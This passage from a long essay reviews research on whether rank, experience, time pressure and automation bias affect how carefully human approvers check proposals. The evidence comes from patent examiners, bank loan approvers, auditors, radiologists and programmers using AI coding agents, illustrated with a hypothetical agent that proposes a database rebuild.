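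Repetition makes the problem worse on the online platforms where researchers recruit. Rinderknecht (2019) reports in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk widely dislike recall tasks about power. Khademi and colleagues cite Rinderknecht's finding that 81% of participants encountered such tasks at least once a month. In their own sample, a quarter of those who did the recall task said they had done one before. Of these, 47% guessed the hypothesis, compared with 37% of newcomers.

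This criticism applies less to the phone advertisement than to questions about risk. Someone who guesses that power is supposed to make people bold can claim to be bold. But a participant who has read one version of an advertisement doesn't know that another exists, and so can't easily make the ratings of the two match. The same is true of the snack. The criticism applies more to the chef experiment, because everyone saw both candidates. Participants who had just written that people expect good judgment from a boss could try to show it by rating the two candidates far apart.

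It is also uncertain whether recall tasks reliably make people feel powerful. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* reports five attempts to confirm that power improves motor skill, none of which found a strong effect. The memories participants wrote down differed greatly in how much power they described, but participants' own sense of power changed less, and in two of the five experiments it did not change significantly. Posture experiments are even weaker evidence. *Power and Persuasion* cites as evidence a 1983 experiment in which students who lay down distinguished between strong and weak arguments and students who stood up did not. Khademi and colleagues note that later attempts to reproduce the effects of powerful poses found that the poses changed only how powerful people said they felt.

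Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that replications have failed because a memory of power affects people only if it comes to mind easily. In their first experiment, with 97 people, recalling power raised confidence by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The increase was more than a point among those who found the memory easy to recall and zero among those who found it hard. In the next two experiments, with 146 and 100 people, recalling power had no significant overall effect on disobedience or on willingness to break a speed limit, and an effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for ease of recall. The researchers included Rucker and Galinsky, whose earlier work relied on this recall task. If their explanation is right, students may show less of an effect than executives, who have more memories of power to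 draw on.

Even a sound experiment may not show whether power changed the powerful group or lack of power changed the powerless one. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared powerful people only with powerless ones. Only 17% included powerful, powerless and neutral groups. In more than half of the studies without a neutral group, researchers still attributed the result to high power. The phone experiment's comparison of bosses with employees has the same weakness. Being a boss may have made students careless, or being an employee may have made them unusually careful. In the first case, an organisation might worry about its senior approvers. In the second, senior approvers may be reading as well as anyone normally does, and junior approvers may be reading more closely because they feel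 exposed.

Rank differs from all these tasks in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. It lasts for years, so its holder may stop noticing it, or the confidence it brings may become a habit. People with rank also have duties and superiors, which a student playing a boss for a few minutes does not have. Rank does not guarantee a feeling of power either. A head of engineering with the chief executive on the phone may feel less powerful than a second-year engineer working alone at night. *Power and Persuasion* cites research which found that most people often feel powerful in daily life, whether or not they hold a powerful position.

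The experiments therefore justify checking whether an organisation's senior approvers read less carefully, but not assuming that they do. The best evidence for the effect comes from experiments in which people judged a phone, a snack and two chefs. The same research suggests that the effect can reverse when people think about what their role requires. The largest experiment measured risk-taking rather than reading, and found almost no effect.

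The difference between ranks may also be smaller than the difference between bosses and employees in the laboratory. In the snack experiment, the imagined boss gave instructions and judged the results, and the employees could not judge the boss. Anyone who approves an agent's proposals, including the second-year engineer, has much the same relation to the agent. If feeling like a boss makes people read less, it may affect him too.

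## What changes when reviewers are promoted

Laboratory experiments give people power for only a few minutes, so they cannot show how years in a higher position affect how carefully someone checks. Better evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), whose examiners grant or refuse patent applications throughout their careers. Each promotion raises an examiner's rank and cuts her time per case on a known date, while her experience grows gradually. Researchers can therefore partly separate the effects of rank, time and experience, which usually change together. None of this evidence concerns familiarity with an AI agent.

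### Approval by default

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited period. The examiner decides whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step beyond what people already knew. She reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and sends the applicant a first decision. Usually she refuses at least part of the application, and the applicant narrows it or argues back. The whole review takes an average of 19 hours, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

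The law presumes that a patent application qualifies, so an examiner must grant the patent unless she can state a reason for refusing it. A review cut short therefore ends in a grant unless she has already found a problem. Showing that an invention is obvious also takes much longer than showing that it is not new. To show that it is not new, she needs a single earlier document that covers all of it, whereas for obviousness she usually has to piece several documents together and explain why a skilled person would have thought of combining them.

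### Comparing different examiners

In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001. Examiners in their first two years granted about 66% of their applications, and those with at least eight years' experience granted 11 percentage points more. The experienced examiners also added fewer prior-art documents to the patents they granted, about 4.8 compared with 6.6 for the newest examiners. About 24% of the experienced examiners' patents were granted without a refusal, compared with roughly 10% for the newest.

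Experienced examiners might need fewer documents because they know where to look. Lemley and Sampat checked which applications these examiners were granting by looking up about 2,700 that inventors had also filed at the European Patent Office. Experience made no significant difference to the American decision on applications that the European office granted. Among those it rejected, the newest American examiners granted about 54% and the most experienced about 65%.

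The European office makes mistakes too, but its rejections can serve as a rough marker of faulty applications. On that basis, the newest examiners caught about 46% of faulty applications and wrongly refused 11% of sound ones, while the most experienced caught about 35% and wrongly refused 8%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 for the newest examiners and 1.0 for the most experienced, and the threshold for refusing (c) was about 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. The experienced examiners were thus about as good at telling faulty applications from sound ones, but were less ready to refuse. They may have wanted stronger grounds for refusal, or they may have skipped the search needed to find them.

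Comparing different patent examiners at one moment cannot show why those with more experience grant more patents. Experienced examiners have fewer hours per application, and their technical knowledge may be out of date. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave, although Lemley and Sampat found that examiners who left by the end of 2006 had granted patents at much the same rate as the rest. About 91% of examiners with at least eight years' experience could sign decisions without a supervisor, compared with 10% of those with two to four years. Signing authority alone is unlikely to explain the higher grant rate, because examiners with two to four years' experience already granted more than newcomers. But the researchers could not separate its effect from the effects of having less time per application and outdated knowledge.

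### Following the same examiners

Separating these causes requires records of promotions, which Frakes and Wasserman (2017) obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They matched the grades of about 9,000 examiners to some 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and decided by July 2012.

Their method, known as fixed effects, compares each examiner only with herself. Suppose one examiner grants 60% of her applications before a promotion and 65% after it, while a more lenient colleague goes from 75% to 80%. The researchers would use the five-point rise for each examiner, not the 15-point gap between them. Any lasting trait, such as a lenient temperament, therefore cancels out. The researchers also removed changes that affected the whole office in a given year.

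The table shows the hours the office allowed per application at each grade, in a complex field and a simple one. The last two columns show the rise in an examiner's grant rate since grade GS-7, in percentage points.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate | Rise with years of experience controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
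| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign first decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Patent examiners at GS-14 had about half the hours per application that they had at GS-7, and their grant rate was 19.0 percentage points higher. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years at the office, in two-year blocks, the increase was 10.8 points. With that control, the estimates for the first two grades above GS-7 are small enough to be due to chance.

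Experience had a different effect from promotion. With grade held constant, examiners' grant rates were about 8 points higher at two to five years' experience than in their first two years. The rates then fell, returning to their initial level by 14 years.

Grant rates also fall while examiners stay in a single grade. Examiners began to grant more when they reached GS-14. Their grant rate had fallen by 2 percentage points by their fifth or sixth year in the grade, and was about 7 points lower from the ninth year, although their hours had not changed. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to develop better reasons for refusing applications, and that each promotion interrupts this learning by giving them less time. The evidence for GS-12 and GS-13 comes from the minority who are promoted slowly, but more than a fifth of examiners who reach GS-14 stay there for at least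 eight years.

Frakes and Wasserman also repeated Lemley and Sampat's comparison of different examiners and found the same steady rise with experience. When they compared each examiner with herself over time, they found a rise and then a fall, even before they took grade into account. Long-serving examiners were therefore probably more lenient to begin with. An organisation that compares its head of engineering with a second-year engineer could likewise mistake a difference between the two people for an effect of seniority.

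Examiners also seemed to do less work on each application after promotion. The prior art listed on a patent comes partly from the applicant and partly from the examiner's search. The examiner's share, 54.5% on average, was 4.0 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Obviousness made up 45.4% of the grounds for refusal on average, and that share also fell, by 4.4 points. Both changes are small compared with the rise in grants, and the examiner's share of prior art is a crude measure of searching that covers only granted patents.

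The researchers had no record of which grants were mistakes, so they looked at what happened to the patents afterwards. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force and tend to drop those that are not worth the fee. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight, if an examiner had granted it at GS-14 rather than GS-7. Patents granted at GS-14 were also cited by about 6% fewer later patents than those granted at GS-11.

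Frakes and Wasserman infer that the additional patents were of below-average quality. But those patents can explain only part of the drop in renewals. The study's figures imply grant rates of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 are additional ones. Even if none of these had been renewed, the renewal rate would have fallen by at most 26 points, not 42. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the kind of invention or weaker examination of patents that would have passed anyway. Renewal also measures a patent's worth to its owner, who may let a valid patent lapse because it has no value to them.

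### Less time or less supervision

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that promoted examiners grant more patents because they have less time. They estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 patents a year. But the top promotions also reduce review by colleagues, which might itself lead examiners to grant more. Up to GS-13, a colleague with full signing authority must review an examiner's decisions. The examiner then gains the right to sign first decisions alone, and at GS-14 the right to sign all decisions.

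The researchers first answer that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which left formal supervision unchanged. Without the control for years of experience, 13.5 points of the 19.0-point rise had occurred by GS-13. With the control, only 5.0 points of a 10.8-point rise had occurred by then. The other 5.8 points came with the two steps that removed supervision, though these steps account for only about a fifth of the lost hours. The controlled estimate may understate the effect of early promotions, which usually come within a year and are hard to tell apart from experience. Still, lost supervision could explain part of the rise. The examiner's share of prior art also suggests this, since it hardly changed over the last two steps while grants continued to rise.

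Frakes and Wasserman also report that refusals for obviousness, which take the most time, fell the most and the most consistently. Refusals because an invention was useless or of a kind that nobody can patent did not fall at all. This pattern would make sense if examiners were short of time, but examiners who simply wanted less work would also drop the most laborious refusals first.

The changes within a grade are harder to explain by supervision, because supervisors would have had to relax as soon as an examiner was promoted and then watch her more closely each year. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises within a grade too, yet their grant rates eventually fall there. A feeling of power that wears off could produce the same jump and decline, but it is hard to see why an examiner would feel powerful on moving from GS-9 to GS-11 when someone still has to approve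 all her decisions. Time is the best-supported explanation for much of the rise, though the study does not show exactly how much.

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, disputes the idea that senior examiners' quick grants are rubber stamps. Lemley and Sampat had assumed that such grants involved no negotiation, but a chapter written with Pairolero and Teodorescu examines cases in which the examiner amends the application and then grants it. The chapter attributes most of the rise in first-decision grants to learning, with no loss of quality, although it also finds that examination quality differs between junior examiners and those at GS-14. A grant rate counts an amended application as an approval, whereas a catch rate would count the correction as a catch. The same would happen if the head of engineering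 edited the agent's rebuild script to keep the old database and then approved it.

### Who gets which applications

The comparison across grades also assumes that an examiner's applications do not become easier to grant as she is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the share of applications from large companies changed with grade. It was nearly constant from GS-11 upwards but about 4 percentage points lower at GS-7, so the comparison is more reliable among the upper grades. Supervisors had told both pairs of researchers that they assigned applications within a technical team more or less at random.

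Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested the claim of random assignment on 2.7 million applications. About a quarter of their tests rejected the hypothesis that applications are assigned without regard to technology, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The share was more than half in chemistry but only 1 or 2% in computer architecture and software. Supervisors evidently send many applications to examiners who know the technology, but the study found little sign that they reserve the broadest or most valuable applications for particular examiners.

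This weakens any claim that the Patent Office assigned applications to examiners at random, but it does not easily explain why senior examiners grant more patents. Righi and Simcoe found that examiners become more specialised with seniority and that specialised examiners grant slightly fewer patents, so specialisation alone should make senior examiners stricter.

The Patent Office has since changed the hours but still ties them to an examiner's grade. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in October 2019 it had added time for applications with many claims or long descriptions, and for examiners who had the least time. *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025) lists a GS-14 examiner's required output as 1.93 times a GS-7 examiner's, the same ratio as in the table of hours.

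In October 2025 the office raised the standard for satisfactory output from 95% to 100% of the target. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip. The office also began to require supervisors to review every first decision by examiners with signing authority before it goes out, which restores part of the check that promotion removes. If these examiners' grant rates now fall even though they have no more time, lost supervision will seem to explain more of the rise in grant rates after promotion.

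### Distance from the facts

Promoted examiners still read applications themselves. In many other jobs, people who are promoted see less of the facts firsthand and have to base their decisions on what others send them. Liberti and Mian (2008) studied this in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, using the files of all 424 corporate borrowers that a multinational bank in Argentina had in 1998.

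The bank had five levels of approval, and the lowest was the loan officer who handled the firm. The bank's rules set the level for each loan in advance, based on facts such as the loan's size and the firm's industry. The officer then collected the firm's audited accounts, visited its premises and graded qualities such as its managers' professionalism from 1 to 7. Higher-level approvers saw these grades but had not visited the firm.

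At the top three levels, the amount of credit depended more on the accounts and less on the officer's grades. An advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation in a firm's accounts was worth roughly 8% more credit when a higher level decided than when a lower one did. An equal advantage in the officer's grades was worth roughly 7% less. Liberti and Mian found the shift even when they compared firms that the same officer had assessed, so differences between officers do not explain it.

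Distance seems to have mattered more than rank. Approvers at the second level outranked the loan officer but worked in his branch, and they weighed the information much as he did. The shift began at the third level, where 17 of the 54 firms had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The approvers elsewhere relied much less on his grades than those in the branch did. The shift was smaller when the officer had been at the bank for at least seven years, perhaps because approvers had learned how to interpret his judgments.

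Giving the grades less weight may have been sensible, because loan officers may take less care over them when someone else will decide, which would make the grades less informative to a distant approver. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults between loans approved at high and low levels, but Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes defaults a poor test. The files also contained no rejected applications, so nobody can calculate a catch rate.

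*How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) examined a reorganisation of about 2,000 bank branches in India. Adding hierarchy to a branch restricted lending, made loans perform worse and produced more standardised contracts. But more hierarchical branches did better where corruption was common. These results concern the structure of whole branches and don't show how carefully any one approver read a file.

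### From patents and loans to agents' proposals

The patent evidence applies most directly to workload. Suppose the retailer promotes its second-year engineer and gives him twice as many proposals to approve in the same working day. If he then approves a larger share of them, the retailer should check how long he spends on each one before it blames his new rank. It also should not assume that more years in the job will make him careless, since patent examiners who stayed at one grade eventually became stricter.

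The law requires a grant when an examiner finds no reason to refuse, whereas the retailer's agent cannot delete the database until someone consents. A hurried approver still faces a similar imbalance, because approving takes one click, while refusing may mean writing an explanation and leaves the orders database broken. The pressure to approve is strongest where a system requires a reason only for refusals.

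The size of the effect in patent review does not carry over to agent approvals. An examiner whose review is cut from 45 hours to 23 can still do a shorter search, but an approver who has 20 seconds instead of 40 may not open the log. Examiners must also search for evidence that the applicant did not supply, while the time of the retailer's backup is already in the log. Experience may help less with agents, because an agent's typical mistakes may change with the next version of its model, whereas examiners can spend years learning one field of technology.

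The bank's experience suggests that a head of engineering who works far from the team may give weight to the number of tests passed and little to the second-year engineer's remark that the backup looks odd. If she works beside the engineer or has known him for years, she is more likely to take the remark seriously. But often no engineer fills the loan officer's role, and the agent supplies both the figures and the opinion that the rebuild is safe. She would then do well to discount the opinion and check the figures against a source that the agent did not write.

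## Which faults senior and junior reviewers catch

A person can be good at checking an agent's figures but poor at questioning the conclusion it draws from them, or the reverse. The best evidence on how these skills vary with rank comes from auditing. Auditors record their tests of a client's accounts in working papers, which higher-ranking colleagues then review. In several experiments, researchers planted faults in working papers and gave the same papers to reviewers of different ranks. Unlike the records on warrants and patents, these experiments compare reviewers on the same file with known faults.

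The ranks in these experiments run from staff auditor to senior to manager, so an "audit senior" is junior to a manager.

### Mechanical and conceptual faults

*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) describes two kinds of fault in working papers. A mechanical fault is a wrong calculation or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A reviewer needs little judgment to find one, because the entry can be compared with its source. A conceptual fault is a misused procedure or a misread result, as when an auditor stops work even though the result called for more. These faults take much more judgment to find, because every number on the page may be correct.

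An agent's proposal can contain both mechanical and conceptual faults. Suppose the retailer's agent writes that the backup holds 48,200 orders, but the figure in the log is 42,800. That is a mechanical fault, and anyone who compares the two numbers will see it. If the agent confirms that the backup opens without errors and concludes that it can safely delete the live database, the fault is conceptual, because a readable backup may still be incomplete.

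Mechanical faults are not necessarily minor. One wrong word in the deletion command could erase the payments database instead of the orders database.

### What each rank caught

Ramsay compared audit seniors with managers in 1994. According to Gold and colleagues, the seniors were better at finding mechanical faults and the managers at finding conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, compared staff auditors with seniors, using a hypothetical set of working papers. The seniors were better at finding conceptual faults, and the staff auditors were better at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman concluded that reviewers concentrate more on conceptual faults with each step from staff auditor to manager.

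*Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found the same division between seniors and managers who reviewed work from the industry they specialised in.

Reviewers of every rank miss many faults. Gold and colleagues report that review rarely catches more than half of the seeded faults, even in highly simplified experiments. In the more realistic setting that Owhoso and colleagues used, reviewers caught fewer than half of the faults overall, although industry specialists caught 75% of the faults common in their industry. These overall rates don't show how large the gap between ranks is, but they do show that a head of engineering who misses half of the seeded faults in a test is not necessarily rubber-stamping, since professional reviewers who know they are looking for errors do little better.

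The participants already held their ranks, so the experiments cannot separate rank from the experience that comes with it. Managers are probably better at catching conceptual faults because they have worked for longer. They may be weaker on mechanical faults because they lack practice, since they review audit tests but seldom carry them out. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, tested the value of practice with 76 accounting students who stood in for new staff auditors. Some first carried out an audit test of a company's investments, while others reviewed someone else's. All then reviewed working papers for a second company. Those who had carried out the test caught more of the mechanical faults.

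If practice has the same effect in engineering, the second-year engineer will compare the order counts because he restored a database last month and remembers what can go wrong. The head of engineering, who hasn't restored one in years, may overlook them. The cause would be her distance from the details, which she could reduce by occasionally restoring a database herself.

Carrasco also found that students caught more faults when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, even though the auditor was not going to review their work. A senior colleague's presence may therefore improve an approval even when someone else makes the decision.

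*A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found that seniors and managers also differed outside the laboratory, both in how extensively they reviewed and in the relative time they spent on forming an opinion and on documentation.

### Pairs of reviewers

Senior and junior reviewers tend to miss different faults, so a mixed pair can catch more faults than a pair of the same rank. Harding and Trotman pooled the results of individual reviewers and found that a staff auditor and a senior together outperformed two staff auditors or two seniors.

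Suppose, for illustration, that an audit senior catches 60% of mechanical faults and 40% of conceptual ones, a manager catches 40% of mechanical faults and 60% of conceptual ones, and a file contains equal numbers of both. Either reviewer alone catches half of the faults. If each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's, two seniors catch 84% of the mechanical faults and 64% of the conceptual ones, or 74% overall. A senior and a manager catch 76% of each. Adding a second senior therefore raises the overall rate by 24 percentage points, and adding a manager instead raises it by only two more. The real advantage of mixing ranks may be larger, because two people with the same training probably overlook the same things.

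Owhoso and colleagues compared real teams with pooled pairs, whose members work separately. The pooled pairs caught more mechanical faults but did no better on conceptual ones. In a real team, the manager may leave the arithmetic to the senior, and the senior may expect the manager to notice anything serious.

This pattern did not hold when auditors reviewed work from an industry outside their specialism. They were ineffective at finding faults, and real teams did worse than pooled individuals on both kinds. High rank did not make up for a lack of knowledge of the field. A head of engineering who rose through the mobile app team may be no better than her junior colleague at judging a database repair.

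A junior reviewer who notices a fault helps only if he reports it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors how they would handle an error they found after the review had ended. Auditors were less willing to report it if their office punished mistakes than if it accepted them as normal. They were also less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both differences appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. Punishing mistakes may therefore discourage staff from reporting the kind of fault that junior reviewers are best at finding. An approver of AI agents' actions might report faults more readily than these auditors, since reporting them is part of the job.

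Auditing guidance in the 1990s recommended that each rank look only for the kind of fault it was expected to catch better. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested this with 35 managers and 39 seniors. Half did a specialised review, in which seniors concentrated on mechanical faults and managers on conceptual ones, and the other half looked for everything. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate, and Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, add that they also took longer on average.

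One possible reason is that a detail is often the first sign of a conceptual fault. In the original database example, an approver has to notice that the backup dates from two in the morning and understand that restoring it would erase every later order. Someone who looks only at the agent's reasoning may miss the time, and someone who only compares numbers will find that the time in the proposal matches the log.

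Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have reviewed. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that auditors were more confident in their judgments than their accuracy justified. Staff and seniors did not differ in this for either kind of fault, so an organisation should not rely on approvers of either rank to say how many faults they miss. The result does not cover managers, so it cannot rule out that greater power adds to overconfidence.

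### Expertise and wrong suggestions from AI

These experiments concern the work of human colleagues, and little research on audit teams deals with machines. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, 2026) found that only seven of 79 papers from 1999 to 2023 dealt with technology. An agent that proposes an action is also recommending it, so automation bias may cause an approver to miss a fault they could find unaided.

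Medical experiments are the most direct test of whether expertise protects against this, because researchers can show doctors a wrong suggestion about a case with a known answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

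Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 invented written cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement.

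| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases: early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the mammogram experiment, experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, so an organisation that judged approvers only on correct proposals would have seen no reason to prefer an experienced one. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but even they misjudged over half of the images.

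The advanced trainees were hardly affected, although they had far fewer years of practice than the most experienced radiologists. Their task was probably easier, because they read a description of the image instead of interpreting it themselves, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced trainees rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage trainees. Since both groups were still in training, the difference is more likely to come from knowledge than from formal authority.

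Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, compared how the same doctors judged the same cases with and without AI, which neither earlier experiment did. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without it. In half of the scans, the system had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Without the AI's marks, the inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings of these vessels. With the marks, the figure fell to 23%. For the moderately experienced it fell from 60% to 47%, a change that could be due to chance, and for the very experienced it stayed at 63%.

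The very experienced radiologists were also the fastest. They spent an average of 118 seconds on a scan with the AI, compared with 164 seconds for the inexperienced radiologists. A short approval time therefore doesn't rule out expert checking, though each group had only three radiologists, so the difference may reflect the individuals as much as their experience. The AI did help the inexperienced radiologists find real aneurysms, raising the share they caught from 69% to 100%.

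Expertise may also affect an approver's opinion more than her decision. Two radiologists in this experiment said possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. If an automatic scanner flags a repair, a head of engineering might likewise refuse it even though she considers it sound.

### Where expertise gives less protection

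Time pressure can cancel some of the benefit of experience. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds. Their reliance on the AI averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely).

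Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15). The ten-second limit raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step of experience reduced it. An organisation that wants more independent approvals may therefore gain as much by giving an approver more time as by replacing her with someone who has five more years in the field.

The AI improved the specialists' estimates on average, so relying on it less is not always better. But in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a specialist's initial estimate was on the right side of a diagnostic threshold and moved to the wrong side after they saw the AI's estimate. In another 29, the estimate moved from the wrong side to the right side. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

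General expertise also gives little protection when it does not apply to the question. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) presented 105 physicians, who averaged 13 years' experience, with an invented drug for an invented disease. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or slightly sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered whatever their label. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels did not matter.

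Most did not. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the high label and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Because they treated fewer patients in the second group, they also had less evidence about whether the label was right. An approver is in a similar position when an agent marks some of its proposals "low risk" and she doesn't know what the mark is based on. If she opens only the proposals without the mark, she will rarely find out when the mark is wrong.

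Evidence from other studies is mixed. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, found no significant difference in errors by experience with mammography or with AI, though a pilot may be too small to detect one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker, or absent, where experts did tasks that matched their real work. But the survey suggests that motivation explains much of this, because many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. If so, experts may do better partly because they care about the answer, and an expert who has to clear forty proposals in a morning may lose that motivation.

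Training can help people who have no seniority. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their course covers the use of AI, but the researchers could not prove that the course caused the difference, and people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways.

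All these results may overstate how well experts would catch a reliable agent's mistakes. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and about half of the written cases, so an attentive expert would soon have had reason to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the retailer's agent is wrong once in a hundred proposals, the head of engineering will have approved dozens of sound ones before she sees a faulty one.

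Correcting an agent also takes more work than choosing a different category for an image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. Redesigning a database repair takes a lot of work, even for a reviewer who knows exactly what is wrong with it.

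### Checking less or looking for something else

A senior approver who misses more faults than a junior one may be checking less or looking for different kinds of faults. Comparing their overall catch rates doesn't show which, because those rates depend on which faults the proposals contain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the head of engineering catches 30% of mechanical faults and 70% of conceptual ones, while the second-year engineer catches 60% and 35%.

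| Faults in the test | Head's catch rate | Second-year engineer's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% mechanical, 20% conceptual | 38% | 55% |
| 20% mechanical, 80% conceptual | 62% | 40% |

The first test would make the head look careless and the second her junior colleague, though neither person has changed how they work. Seeded faults are likely to make the head look careless if the people who plant them choose wrong numbers and names, which are easy to invent and are clearly faults.

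This does not excuse the head's misses. If she never compares the database name in the proposal with the one in the request, she is checking that part of the proposal less, and a mistake there could do as much damage as any error of reasoning. Showing her which details she tends to skip would probably help more than telling her to be more careful in general.

The audit experiments do not prove that senior approvers will catch conceptual faults in daily work, where they may have less time for each review. When patent examiners were promoted and had fewer hours per application, they relied less on obviousness, the ground for refusal that takes the most work. A head of engineering may know that a readable backup can still be incomplete, but also needs time to ask what it contains.

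## How experienced people approve the work of AI agents

No known experiment has compared how many faults approvers of different rank catch in the same proposals from an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from records of programmers using agents, and most of it concerns years of work, familiarity with an agent or standing within a project. These records, like the log of Utah's search warrants, usually do not show which proposals were faulty.

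Many of the records are pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer or an agent submits to a project. The changes take effect when someone merges them into the project's code. Reviewers can take days over a pull request and can often undo it after merging, whereas the person approving the deletion of the retailer's database doesn't have days to decide and can't undo the deletion.

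### Years of experience

In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed how 86,665 developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to a summary of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. If that increase is proportional, and one developer accepts 50 of every 100 edits, a developer with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53.

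The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority, so it concerns years of work and does not show whether people in higher positions accept more than people in lower ones.

Unlike with agents, less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions from autocomplete, which guesses the next few lines as a developer types. This suggests that experienced developers aren't simply less careful, because then they would probably accept more from both tools. But it doesn't show that they check agents' code well, because the tools differ. An agent's work depends on how well the developer described the task, whereas autocomplete needs no instructions. Agents' changes can also be much longer, and an experienced developer who can see at a glance that a single suggested line is wrong may not read several hundred changed lines with the same care.

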